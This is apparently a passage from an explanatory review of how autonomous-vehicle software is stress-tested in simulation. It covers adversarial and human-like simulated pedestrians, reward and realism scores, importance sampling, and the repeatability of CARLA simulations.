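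The reward doesn't quite rank pedestrian behaviour by likelihood, because it uses a logarithm. The penalty is log 4 = 1.39 for one deviation of three standard deviations and 3 × log 2 = 2.08 for three deviations of one standard deviation each, so the single large deviation earns a higher reward. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, however, the three small deviations are about 20 times as likely.

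They compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the choices it has tried, finishes each new branch with random choices, and returns more often to branches that earned high rewards. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes the positions and speeds as input and outputs the next choice. After each batch of simulations, the program adjusts the network to make high-reward choices more likely.

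| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The neural network found more likely collisions every time. Part of the gap comes from tiny sensor errors that the tree search could not reduce to zero. Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% as many steps as the tree search, but in the middle row it needed 43%. The tree search's step counts are the average for one search multiplied by 100, to allow for repeated searches. A single tree search from the 4-metre start found a collision after about 18,500 steps, long before the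 network had finished training.

That start also produced the most useful result. The pedestrian did little more than keep walking, and the car hit them because its driving program ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road. The remedy is to make the program account for people on the pavement too. In the other two cases the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues concluded that there was nothing for a designer to fix.

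### Pedestrians who walk into a stopped car

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) showed that the search could favour collisions caused by the pedestrians. They placed two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and counted it as a failure if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car. With the original reward, the search found 25 failures, all caused by the pedestrians. Typically, the lead car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then walked right up to the car. The reward treats all collisions alike, and having a pedestrian walk into a stationary car is an easy way to produce one.

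One remedy was to count a collision only when the car had behaved improperly, which the team judged using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal driving rules. The rules define a minimum safe distance, and a car that gets closer must brake at a set rate or harder. The team set the reaction delay to zero and the braking to 0.7 g, so a car at 9 metres per second needs 9² ÷ (2 × 6.86) = 5.9 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. This is the same calculation as for the near edge of the precondition zone, but the team used it to judge the car's response as well as the situation.

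The new reward depends on the share of time steps in which the car responded improperly, and a collision counts only if that share is above a threshold. As printed, the formula gives a larger penalty when the car behaved worse among runs that don't count, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The results suggest that this is a misprint, since the car had responded improperly at some point in every collision under the new reward, whereas most collisions under the original reward were not the car's fault. In one collision under the new reward, sensor errors led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

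The other remedy was a bonus for collisions whose paths differed from those already found. With this bonus, pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 failures in the scene with two cars. In another 4, the car didn't brake enough for a pedestrian, and in the remaining 6, the second car came too close to the first. The failures caused by pedestrians, 60% of the total, still gave the designer little to fix. Corso and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and left combining them for future work.

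A precondition that the car must be moving would have helped here, because a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car could not then activate the assertion.

### Later versions of the search

In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) replaced the likelihood in the reward with people's judgements. People labelled moments of simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe, and a neural network trained to predict these labels guided the search. In one of two starting arrangements, the median share of time steps with an improper response rose from 21% to 32%.

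These experiments used simple driving programs. By contrast, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The danger came from a car cutting in ahead of the truck, not from a pedestrian, and the search controlled only the errors in the truck's estimate of the car's position.

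Alongside adaptive stress testing, they used diffusion-based failure sampling, introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). The method uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise, step by step, into sequences of sensor errors that resemble its training examples. The program generates sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats.

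| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-likelihood (closer to zero is likelier) | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing produced 280 collisions, but they all followed much the same pattern and depended on very unlikely sensor errors. The diffusion model produced only nine, but these were more varied and far more plausible, so they may well be more useful to a team deciding what to fix. Random sensor errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, but this doesn't prove that the truck is safe, because the result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.15%.

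Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, and the other five as failures of the planner. As with the precondition zone, this classification depends on when the measurement starts. The required braking rises while the truck delays braking, so a slow reaction can make an avoidable collision look unavoidable.

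*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that caused a collision in up to 21.34% of runs.

### Pedestrians trained only to be hit

Much of the research aims simply to make the car fail. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at a car maker which questions about testing mattered most. Two questions tied for first, at 4.4 out of 5: how to test driving systems built as a single neural network, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The team found 16 suitable studies on the first question, all mainly about generating critical scenarios, and one on the second.

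One of the 16 is by Yang and colleagues (2023), whose pedestrian learns by trial and error to collide with the car. The work grew out of Yuhang Yang's master's thesis, *Suicidal Pedestrian*. In the CARLA simulator, the pedestrian starts anywhere within a limited distance of the car and can then walk freely. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, reports in its summary *Generation of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* that Yang trained the pedestrian with two different rewards, one for any collision and one for a collision at high speed. The pedestrian exposed wrong decisions by both of the two driving systems it was tested on, which had learned by imitation.

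*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and Redmill, 2023) bases the pedestrian's reward on momentum (mass times speed), so the pedestrian seeks out severe collisions.

A reward for impact speed encourages the pedestrian to step out close to the car. With the Highway Code's reaction time and braking, a car travelling at 9 metres per second stops for a pedestrian who appears 13 metres ahead. If the pedestrian appears 11 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 3.7 metres per second, and at 5 metres it hits them at full speed because the brakes haven't come on yet. The reward is therefore highest where the car can do least to avoid a collision, which is the stretch of road that the Bristol rule excludes. A pedestrian who steps out there can still expose a fault, such as the car failing to brake at all, but someone has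 to separate the runs that show a fault from those in which the collision was merely unavoidable.

### Pedestrians from language and diffusion models

*ChatScene* (2024) uses a language model to generate crossings. In one, a pedestrian standing behind a bus stop sprints into the road and stops in front of the car. *ChatScene* then looks up matching pieces of code in Scenic, the scenario language, and assembles a simulation from them.

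Language models can invent a situation more easily than they can time it. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* that the language models of the time were poor at fine adjustments and tended to suggest a round value such as 50 where 51.7 was needed. Their program therefore switches between a language model and small random changes. A crossing also needs fine adjustment, because the precondition zone lasts only one second. It makes sense to use a language model to choose a setting such as a bus stop, and a formula to calculate when the pedestrian steps out.

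Generated crossings can also reveal faults in real cars. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a test that recreated one on a closed road, with a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position and the car running at limited speed. The car reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs (73.3%). With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 45% and 92%. Testing a human driver on the same crossing would help show how much of this was the software's fault.

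The most elaborate method so far comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*. They extracted 422 dangerous encounters from 10,352 traffic videos and used them to train a diffusion model that generates pedestrians' paths. A separate controller decides where the pedestrian should meet the car. It considers points along the car's future path that the pedestrian can reach in time and gives each one a cost:

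cost = (change of direction ÷ 180°) + (change of speed ÷ maximum speed)

If the maximum speed is 4 metres per second and the pedestrian is walking at 1.4, turning by 45° at the same speed has a penalty of 0.25. Turning by 90° and doubling the speed has a penalty of 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. The controller usually picks a low-penalty point, with some randomness for variety, and updates the pedestrian's direction every 0.4 seconds. Another diffusion model adds the body movements, and the program inserts the finished pedestrian into a photorealistic reconstruction of a real street.

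Liu and colleagues tested seven driving models that plan directly from camera images. Across 88 such scenes, the models' mean driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4. A large drop was expected, because the controller aims for contact, from a graze to a deep collision. How much of the drop reflects poor driving depends on how many crossings left the car enough room to stop.

Simulated pedestrians can also learn to get out of the way. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained pedestrians and cars on 336 dangerous real encounters so that they would take evasive action as people do.

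### How the goal changes the test

A programmed pedestrian can aim to activate the assertion, to cause a collision, or to find the likeliest collision. These goals select different tests even on the same street. Suppose the car drives at 9 metres per second and normally stops in 12 metres, and its software brakes only for people it detects in the road. Here are three possible runs:

| Run | Result | Goal: activate the assertion | Goal: hardest collision | Goal: likeliest collision |
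|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks into the car's path 14 m ahead, and the sensors work | The car stops 2 m short | Counts | Rejected | Rejected |
| The pedestrian does the same, but for half a second the sensors place them on the pavement | The car hits them at 5.8 m/s | Counts | Second choice | First choice |
| A pedestrian dashes out 5 m ahead, and the sensors work | The car hits them at 9 m/s | Doesn't count | First choice | Second choice |

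The last column depends on some assumptions, because "likeliest" means most likely under the tester's own model of pedestrians and sensors. For example, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, a sensor error of two standard deviations in each of five steps would have a reward of −5 × log 3 = −5.5 under the formula of Koren and colleagues. A dash that takes five steps of acceleration at five standard deviations would have a reward of −5 × log 6 = −9.0, so the search would select the sensor error. But with better sensors, the same error might count as six standard deviations, and its reward would drop to −9.7. The search would then select the dash, although neither the street nor the driving software had changed.

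A Bristol test ends on activation, so the walk at 14 metres counts as the same success whether or not the sensors fail. The test provides a fair situation but does not search for the conditions under which the car would fail in it. The pedestrian that seeks the hardest collision quickly finds a failure, but in a run where the software did nothing wrong.

Whether a pedestrian's dash at 5 metres should count against the car is partly a matter of judgement. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, a driving system should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users, but nobody has a method for defining exactly how much. The precondition zone is one way to set that limit, based on physics rather than on who is to blame.

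The zone could also be part of the search. A combined reward might look like this:

- 0 for a collision after a pedestrian has activated the assertion
- −1,000 for each metre of clearance if the assertion was active and the car avoided the pedestrian
- −100,000 if nobody activated the assertion, even if there was a collision
- the usual small penalty for every unlikely step

In the example, the clean stop would score −2,000, the sensor error −5.5 and the dash about −100,000. The search would first find fair crossings, then the most likely way for the car to fail at one. This is a version of the vacuity-aware search that Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues tried on an engine model. Unlike the Bristol experiments, this search needs a vehicle under test that can brake.

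## Making simulated pedestrians behave like people

When a test ends in a collision, engineers look at how the pedestrian moved before they change any code. If the pedestrian swerved into a braking car at a sprint, they may dismiss the failure because no human would do that. But if the simulated pedestrians are too crude, walking at one speed and never stopping or turning back, the tests miss some faults.

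Suppose a pedestrian on the Bristol street steps off the near kerb when the car is 30 metres away. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives in the middle of its lane at 9 metres per second. At a steady 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian clears its path after 2.8 seconds, half a second before the car arrives. Software that expects people to keep walking can hold its speed without hitting them. But if the pedestrian walks for one second, stops for one second and then walks on, they are right in front of the car when it arrives. The car was 21 metres away when they stopped, so it had room to brake. The proximity pedestrian would never expose this fault in the software, because it keeps crossing once it has started.

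Chance and colleagues wanted crossings that are rare on real roads but still realistic. Their score for natural behaviour was meant to encourage this.

### What the Bristol realism score measures

At one point lost per tick, five more per tick in the road and 100 gained for entering the precondition zone, four pedestrians would score as follows:

| Pedestrian | Ticks | Ticks in the road | Enters the zone | Score |
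|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps straight out in front of the car | 1 | 1 | Yes | 94 |
| Waits at the kerb, then steps out in front of the car | 6 | 1 | Yes | 89 |
| Waits, steps off and hesitates in the road | 6 | 3 | Yes | 79 |
| Waits on the pavement until the car has passed | 11 | 0 | No | −11 |

The first pedestrian gets the highest possible score for behaviour most people would consider reckless, while the last gets the lowest score in the table for doing what most people would do. Nothing can make up for missing the zone, because someone who spends all 11 ticks in the road and enters the zone on the last tick still scores 34.

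Only the penalty for time in the road relates to realism. Chance and colleagues justify it with the general observation that people walk on pavements and cross roads. They added the one-point deduction to encourage shorter tests, and the 100 points reward a successful test.

The published averages include only successful tests. With one pedestrian, every run in the average therefore earned the 100 points, and all four behaviours scored about the same, including the one that moves at random. The score also did not distinguish the election rule from the proximity rule, though the team considered the election rule more realistic.

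Franco-Vivo used a similar score and got an odd result. A single pedestrian who wandered at random scored −4.2 on the study's scale, while one who walked along the pavement and crossed at a random moment scored −6.0. Neither study compared its scores with the behaviour of real people.

### How people cross

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its simulated pedestrian shows ten patterns found in studies of real crossings. For some patterns, it compares low, medium and high traffic density. In these comparisons, an odds ratio of 2 means the odds of the behaviour doubled with each step up in density.

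| Pattern | What people tend to do | What the simulated pedestrian did |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | Pause before stepping off, more often in dense traffic | Same trend, odds ratio 11.7 |
| Impatience | Accept a smaller gap after a long wait | Accepted gaps it had first refused |
| Time gap | Cross more often if the car will take longer to arrive | Same trend |
| Speed | Cross more often in front of the faster of two cars that are equally many seconds away | Same trend |
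| Slow approach | Set off earlier if a yielding car approaches slowly | Same trend |
| Early stop | Set off earlier if a yielding car stops further back | Same trend |
| Giving up | Step off, then return to the kerb | More often in dense traffic, odds ratio 2.8 |
| Evasion | Run or step back when in danger | Odds ratio 2.3 for stepping back, 1.1 for running |
| Crossing in one go | Do so in light traffic | Less often as traffic grew denser |
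| Crossing lane by lane | Do so in dense traffic | Same trend, odds ratio 2.3 |

The evidence for running is weak, since an odds ratio of 1.1 is barely different from no effect.

A car that is four seconds away is 36 metres away at 20 mph and 72 metres away at 40 mph. If people judge partly by distance, the faster car looks safer to cross in front of, although it needs about three times as far to stop. A simulated pedestrian with a time-based trigger steps out at the same time gap whatever the car's speed, which is good for reaching the precondition zone but isn't how people behave.

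### A pedestrian with human limits

Wang, Ebel and colleagues gave the pedestrian human limitations and a reward, and it learned the ten patterns by trial and error in CARLA. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses whether to stop, walk at 1.2 metres per second, run at 3 or step back at 2. It perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and misjudges their distance by a random amount. Each change in its movement takes effect after about 0.35 seconds.

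The pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a car hits it. There are smaller penalties for lost time, near misses, running and stepping back, and a small bonus for progress. If p is the chance of being hit, and the smaller terms are left out, a crossing is worth:

40 × (1 − p) − 120 × p = 40 − 160p

This is positive until p reaches 25%, so the pedestrian would accept almost a one-in-four chance of being hit rather than never cross. It can usually do better by waiting for a larger gap. Still, how much risk it accepts depends on numbers the designers chose, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

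During training, the surrounding cars drove at 20 to 50 km/h and did not deliberately give way to pedestrians. In 10,000 test runs, the trained pedestrian got across in 82.3%, failed to cross within a minute in 10.2% and collided with a car in 7.5%. CARLA's default walker collided in 23.3% of 2,000 runs under the same conditions. The trained pedestrian did much better, but its collision rate is still unrealistically high, since a person who crossed four roads a day at that risk would be hit about twice a week. On an unfamiliar map, the collision rate rose to 9.5%, then fell to 8.2% after further training there.

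For four of the ten patterns, the team plotted the results next to measurements of real people. The trends matched, but the exact timing did not. For the other six, they checked only that the behaviour changed in the right direction. The model covers marked crossings but not jaywalking, whereas the Bristol street has no crossing. The cars in the experiment were CARLA's ordinary background traffic, so it is still unknown whether pedestrians who hesitate would expose more faults in a real driving system.

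### Using human-like pedestrians to tune the brakes

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) used human-like pedestrians to test two driving programs, CARLA's built-in one and the open-source Autoware. They used an existing pedestrian model, COMMOTIONS, which earlier work had compared with people in a simulator. Each simulated pedestrian has its own settings for perception, decisions and movement, and may act differently from one run to the next.

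In the simulation, a car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and a pedestrian started two metres from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. Each combination of pedestrian model, driving program and starting time was run 20 times. The human-like pedestrians crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and in nearly all runs at 18 seconds, with no collisions. The CARLA simulator's default pedestrian had several collisions, and how often it crossed first showed no clear trend across starting times. At 6 seconds, CARLA's driving program braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared in over 80% of runs with the default pedestrian, compared with under 20% with the human-like pedestrians.

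A simulated pedestrian who never gets hit may be too easy a test, so the team searched for dangerous encounters. For each of 100 virtual individuals, an optimisation program tried 60 starting times to find the smallest post-encroachment time. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. For eight individuals it fell below 1.5 seconds, though not in every run. Because the search picked the worst moment for each individual, eight in 100 is not an estimate of how often such encounters happen on a real road.

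The team then tuned one setting of CARLA's driving program: the distance at which it begins an emergency stop. The aim was to lose as little time as possible while keeping the post-encroachment time above 1.5 seconds and the braking below 2.5 metres per second squared. They tuned it separately on the eight dangerous encounters, on equally many random encounters with human-like pedestrians, and on equally many with a rule-based "jaywalker" that may dash, freeze in the road or turn back. Finally, they ran each version against the same 100 human-like pedestrians, at the starting times the search had found:

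| Version | Average post-encroachment time | Smallest | Runs with hard braking | Time lost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on dangerous human-like encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Only two versions stayed above 1.5 seconds throughout, the one tuned on the dangerous encounters and the one tuned on the jaywalker. The jaywalker version braked hard more than twice as often as the other. Wang, Dogar and colleagues conclude that exaggerated pedestrians make a car overcautious.

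The comparison favours their own method, however. The 100 encounters include the eight used for tuning, and none of them involves a jaywalker. A fairer test would use new individuals and report how often the car tuned on plausible people hits someone who dashes or freezes. The jaywalker version also loses only a fifth of a second more per encounter, which would be worth it to prevent a collision.

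### Learning from dangerous encounters

Pu and colleagues based their simulated pedestrian's behaviour on drone footage of busy intersections. They trained two neural networks together, one for the car and one for the pedestrian. On 67 encounters held back from training, the predicted positions were off by an average of 7 centimetres, compared with 40 centimetres for the best standard trajectory predictor they tried.

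After further training in CARLA, the two networks generated 198,157 encounters between pedestrians and cars turning right. The shortest time to collision in each encounter had a median of 2.01 seconds, the same as in the footage. The networks take over from simpler rules only when the time to collision falls below five seconds, so the footage influences how pedestrians get out of danger more than whether they step off the kerb.

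The team also asked 51 people with a background in transport to rate 12 videos for realism, from 1 to 5. Four videos showed recorded encounters, four showed generated ones and four showed CARLA's default behaviour. The team excluded seven people whose ratings were erratic or barely varied. Among the other 44, the generated videos scored on average 0.01 points below the recorded ones, with a margin of error of about 0.17. CARLA's videos scored about 1.6 points below both. This is good evidence that the generated movements look natural from above, at least in four scenes. The test didn't cover pedestrians' gaze or posture, which a driving system's cameras might pick up.

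The learned car is a bigger limitation for testing. The two networks learned to avoid collisions together, and a real driving system may not respond as the learned car did. Pu and colleagues suggest keeping the trained pedestrian and replacing the learned car with a driving system, but they don't report trying this. Right-turning cars are also slow, so the results may not apply to a car driving straight ahead at 20 mph.

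All three studies improve on CARLA's default walker, but that walker is a weak baseline. It follows a path to its destination and avoids nearby obstacles, with no model of how people decide to cross.

### Plausible people or the worst possible crossing

Collision-avoidance failures found with plausible pedestrians are hard to dismiss. If a hesitant but ordinary person can cause a collision, the fault is worth fixing, and fixing it shouldn't make the car brake for people who are just standing at the kerb. Wang, Dogar and colleagues argue that unrealistic pedestrians can exaggerate some dangers and hide others.

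However, no model includes everyone. None of the three models represents a drunk person, a child chasing a ball or someone who trips. Recordings of dangerous encounters are scarce, so a model of human behaviour is least certain in the situations where testers most need it. A tester who considers every crossing a human body could physically perform doesn't need a theory of how people decide. If the car avoids every avoidable collision, the likelihood of each crossing doesn't matter.

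But the crossing that is hardest to brake for may not be the one the software handles worst. A sprinting pedestrian is an obvious danger, while one who slows down in the lane may mislead the part of the software that predicts where people will go. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a program to find collisions at a pedestrian crossing. The program steered the pedestrian into the street towards the car, then slowed them somewhat to keep them in front of it for longer. A worst-case search that varies only how fast and how late people step out would miss collisions caused by slowing down.

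The two kinds of test therefore support different claims:

| Result | Plausible pedestrian | Worst physically possible crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes | It copes with people like those in the model | The search found no avoidable crossing that defeats it |
| The car fails at an avoidable crossing | Ordinary people could trigger the fault | The fault exists, but perhaps nobody will ever trigger it |
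| Still unknown | How it copes with people the model leaves out | How often the failure would happen on a real road |

The disagreement is partly about frequency. People do stop halfway across the road and return to the kerb, so the simulated jaywalker may be unrealistic mostly in how often, and when, it freezes or turns back.

### Weighting a test by how often it happens

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three goals for a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A simulated pedestrian that tries to cause a collision serves the first goal, and adaptive stress testing serves the second. The third requires knowing how often real pedestrians behave in each of the simulated ways.

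Testers can still choose dangerous crossings far more often than they occur, as long as they correct for it afterwards. The correction is called importance sampling. Each test gets a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the test programme

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

Suppose one real pedestrian in 1,000 dashes out without looking, and a tester runs 500 dashes and 500 ordinary crossings. The car hits 50 of the dashing pedestrians and one of the ordinary ones, so 5.1% of the tests end in a collision. A dash has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, and an ordinary crossing has a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998. The weighted rate is:

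(50 × 0.002 + 1 × 1.998) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.21%

The single ordinary failure now counts for about 20 times as much as the 50 dashes together. An engineer who looked only at the raw results would probably have started with the dashes. The estimate is uncertain, though, because it depends almost entirely on one collision. With one failure in 500 ordinary crossings, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

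Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied the method to cars that cut in ahead of an automated one. They started from recorded human driving, made risky cut-ins more common, and then corrected the results for this change. They estimated that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on the road.

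Delecki and colleagues applied a more flexible version of the weighted method to their pedestrian crossing, where the car hit the pedestrian in 5.9 of every 100,000 runs. Ordinary random sampling should produce only about three collisions in 50,000 runs, and its estimates of the collision rate were off by 28% on average, compared with 9% for the weighted method. The rate of 5.9 is still specific to the simulation, since it depends on how the researchers assumed pedestrians and sensors normally behave.

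Weighting also can't make up for behaviour that the tests leave out. If some people stop halfway across the road but no simulated pedestrian does, the estimate will miss any failures this causes. A crossing that no human would ever perform gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the estimate, however badly the car did.

Testers can combine the two approaches by using a worst-case search to find dangerous crossings and a model of human behaviour to weight each one by how likely it is. None of the three models from 2026 is ready to provide those weights. In the first, pedestrians' attitude to risk comes from a reward the designers chose. The second represents individual pedestrians but has no record of how often each starting time occurs, and the third was trained only on encounters that were already dangerous. To convert a rate per crossing into a rate per mile, testers would also need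 to know how many people cross in front of the car per mile.

Even with accurate weights, a low rate would not make every failure acceptable. A car that never brakes for running children could have a good average because children seldom run out. Koopman warned about this kind of hidden risk. It would be sensible to publish the weighted rate with a full list of the avoidable crossings that the car failed.

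## Whether the simulator gives the same result twice

To fix a collision, engineers first have to reproduce it. They rerun the crossing, look at what the software did at each step, change the code and run the crossing again. If the collision disappears, they conclude that the change worked, which is only a safe conclusion if the old software would have collided every time. Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the software.

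Suppose a flaky crossing ends in a collision in 70% of runs. An engineer who changes an irrelevant line of code and reruns the crossing once has a 30% chance of seeing no collision. Programs that simplify failing tests have the same problem. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of the test, such as bystanders, and checks whether it still fails. If the program removes an irrelevant bystander and the collision happens not to occur in that run, it puts the bystander back. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts the technique to flaky tests, and notes that several widely used simulators don't give repeatable results, though in theory they should.

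A simulation is deterministic if the same starting conditions and actions always produce the same result. A deterministic simulation can still be unrealistic, for example by computing the same wrong braking distance on every run.

### Why game engines may not repeat themselves

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, software for making video games. A game engine repeatedly reads the inputs, moves everything according to its physics, and draws the picture. Players want a smooth picture and don't need the same actions to have exactly the same outcome twice. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews what can make two runs differ.

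A simulator can give different results on repeated runs if its time step varies. An engine may simulate longer steps when the computer falls behind, to keep up with real time. CARLA starts in this mode by default, and its manual, *Configuring the simulation*, states that such simulations are not repeatable. In a simple physics program that updates a car's speed and then its position at each step, a car braking from 9 metres per second at 6.75 metres per second squared stops in 5.78 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. If a slow computer lengthened the steps to 0.1 seconds, the car would stop in 5.56 metres.

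Thread scheduling can also make results differ between runs. The engine splits its work into threads, which run at the same time on different processor cores, and the operating system decides when each one runs. Their order matters because computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone doesn't make runs differ, because the same sum in the same order always has the same error. A change of order can introduce a tiny difference, which may grow as cars react to one another. Other programs that load the processor compete with the simulator's threads and can disturb their timing further.

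Path-finding can also vary between runs. Unreal Engine plans pedestrians' routes with A*, an algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising route found so far. When two routes look equally good, such as left or right around a bench, CARLA appears to choose based on the order in which it stored the options, so the choice is repeatable unless that order changes.

Collisions may also make results differ between runs, because they trigger extra physics calculations. Memory faults can corrupt a simulation too, but they are so rare that they matter mainly over thousands of hours of computing.

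### Six tests, a thousand times each

The Bristol team measured these effects in CARLA 0.9.6, an old version that runs on Unreal Engine 4.22. Cars and pedestrians followed preset routes at a T-junction. The team fixed the time step at 0.05 seconds and used synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the controlling program before each step. They ran other software alongside the simulator to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95%.

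The team ran each of six tests 1,000 times and allowed a deviation of up to 1 centimetre. A tolerance of a metre would have been too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss. The table shows the standard deviation of position across the repeats, for the road user and moment where it was largest.

| Test | Any load, whole run | Load up to 75%, data after a collision dropped |
|---|---|---|
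| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians collide | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In the tests where a car hit something, the variation between runs exceeded the tolerance at every load, but at loads up to about 75% it did so only after the impact. In the other two tests with cars, the variation exceeded the tolerance only at higher loads. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but did not eliminate it, and tying the simulator to one processor core gave only a 2% improvement.

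In the test with the 59-centimetre deviation, the collision happened after about six seconds. About five seconds later, the position of the second car also began to vary between runs, although that car had not been in the collision. This happened even at 25% load, so using a fast computer does not prevent it.

In the team's initial testing, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who did only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large, which is why the team chose 1,000 repeats.

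Their measure can still miss such runs. If 997 runs agree and three are off by 10 centimetres, the standard deviation is only 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance. Even with the 0.98 centimetres in the table, many runs could have been off by more than 1 centimetre. Reporting the largest distance of any single run from the average would be safer.

### What a twentieth of a second can change

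Those tests did not include any driving software. A real driving system is another source of delay because its commands may reach the simulator one step late. At 9 metres per second, a shift of 0.05 seconds moves the car by 45 centimetres.

Suppose a pedestrian enters the car's path when the car is 12.2 metres away, just inside the precondition zone of 12 to 21 metres. The assertion applies, so a collision is a fail. If the car is 0.05 seconds further along, it is 11.75 metres away, so the same collision counts as unavoidable and the checker records a pass.

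If pedestrians arrive evenly along the 9-metre zone, this shift moves 5% of the valid crossings out of it at the near edge. About as many crossings that were slightly too early move in at the far edge, so the activation rate barely changes. A tester who looked only at that rate would not notice that the results of individual tests had changed. A shift of 1 centimetre would move only about one valid crossing in 900 out of the zone.

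A late command can change whether the car passes inside the zone too. A car that normally stops 30 centimetres short of the pedestrian will hit them at about 1.4 metres per second if it starts braking one step later.

### Newer versions of CARLA

CARLA's developers have worked to make its results repeatable since version 0.9.6. In version 0.9.11, CARLA (2020) added a repeatable mode for background traffic, which needs a seed and works only in synchronous mode. It also changed the animations that follow a collision with a pedestrian, which had been a source of randomness. *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (2021) announced "full physics determinism in synchronous mode".

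Later measurements don't support this for complete driving tests. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin used version 0.9.15 and TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and laser-scanner data. They ran 220 short scenarios ten times each and counted collisions, red-light violations and other faults. The counts differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those had three or more different outcomes. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes cut in ahead of the car under test and caused a severe crash. In other runs it stayed slightly behind, and the car under test recovered from a milder collision.

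Repeated runs diverged in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 of them the difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scene. They also report that the similarity between two runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. That figure exaggerates the difference, because their measure multiplies 480 comparisons together and would fall below 10% even if each pair of readings or commands were 99.5% alike.

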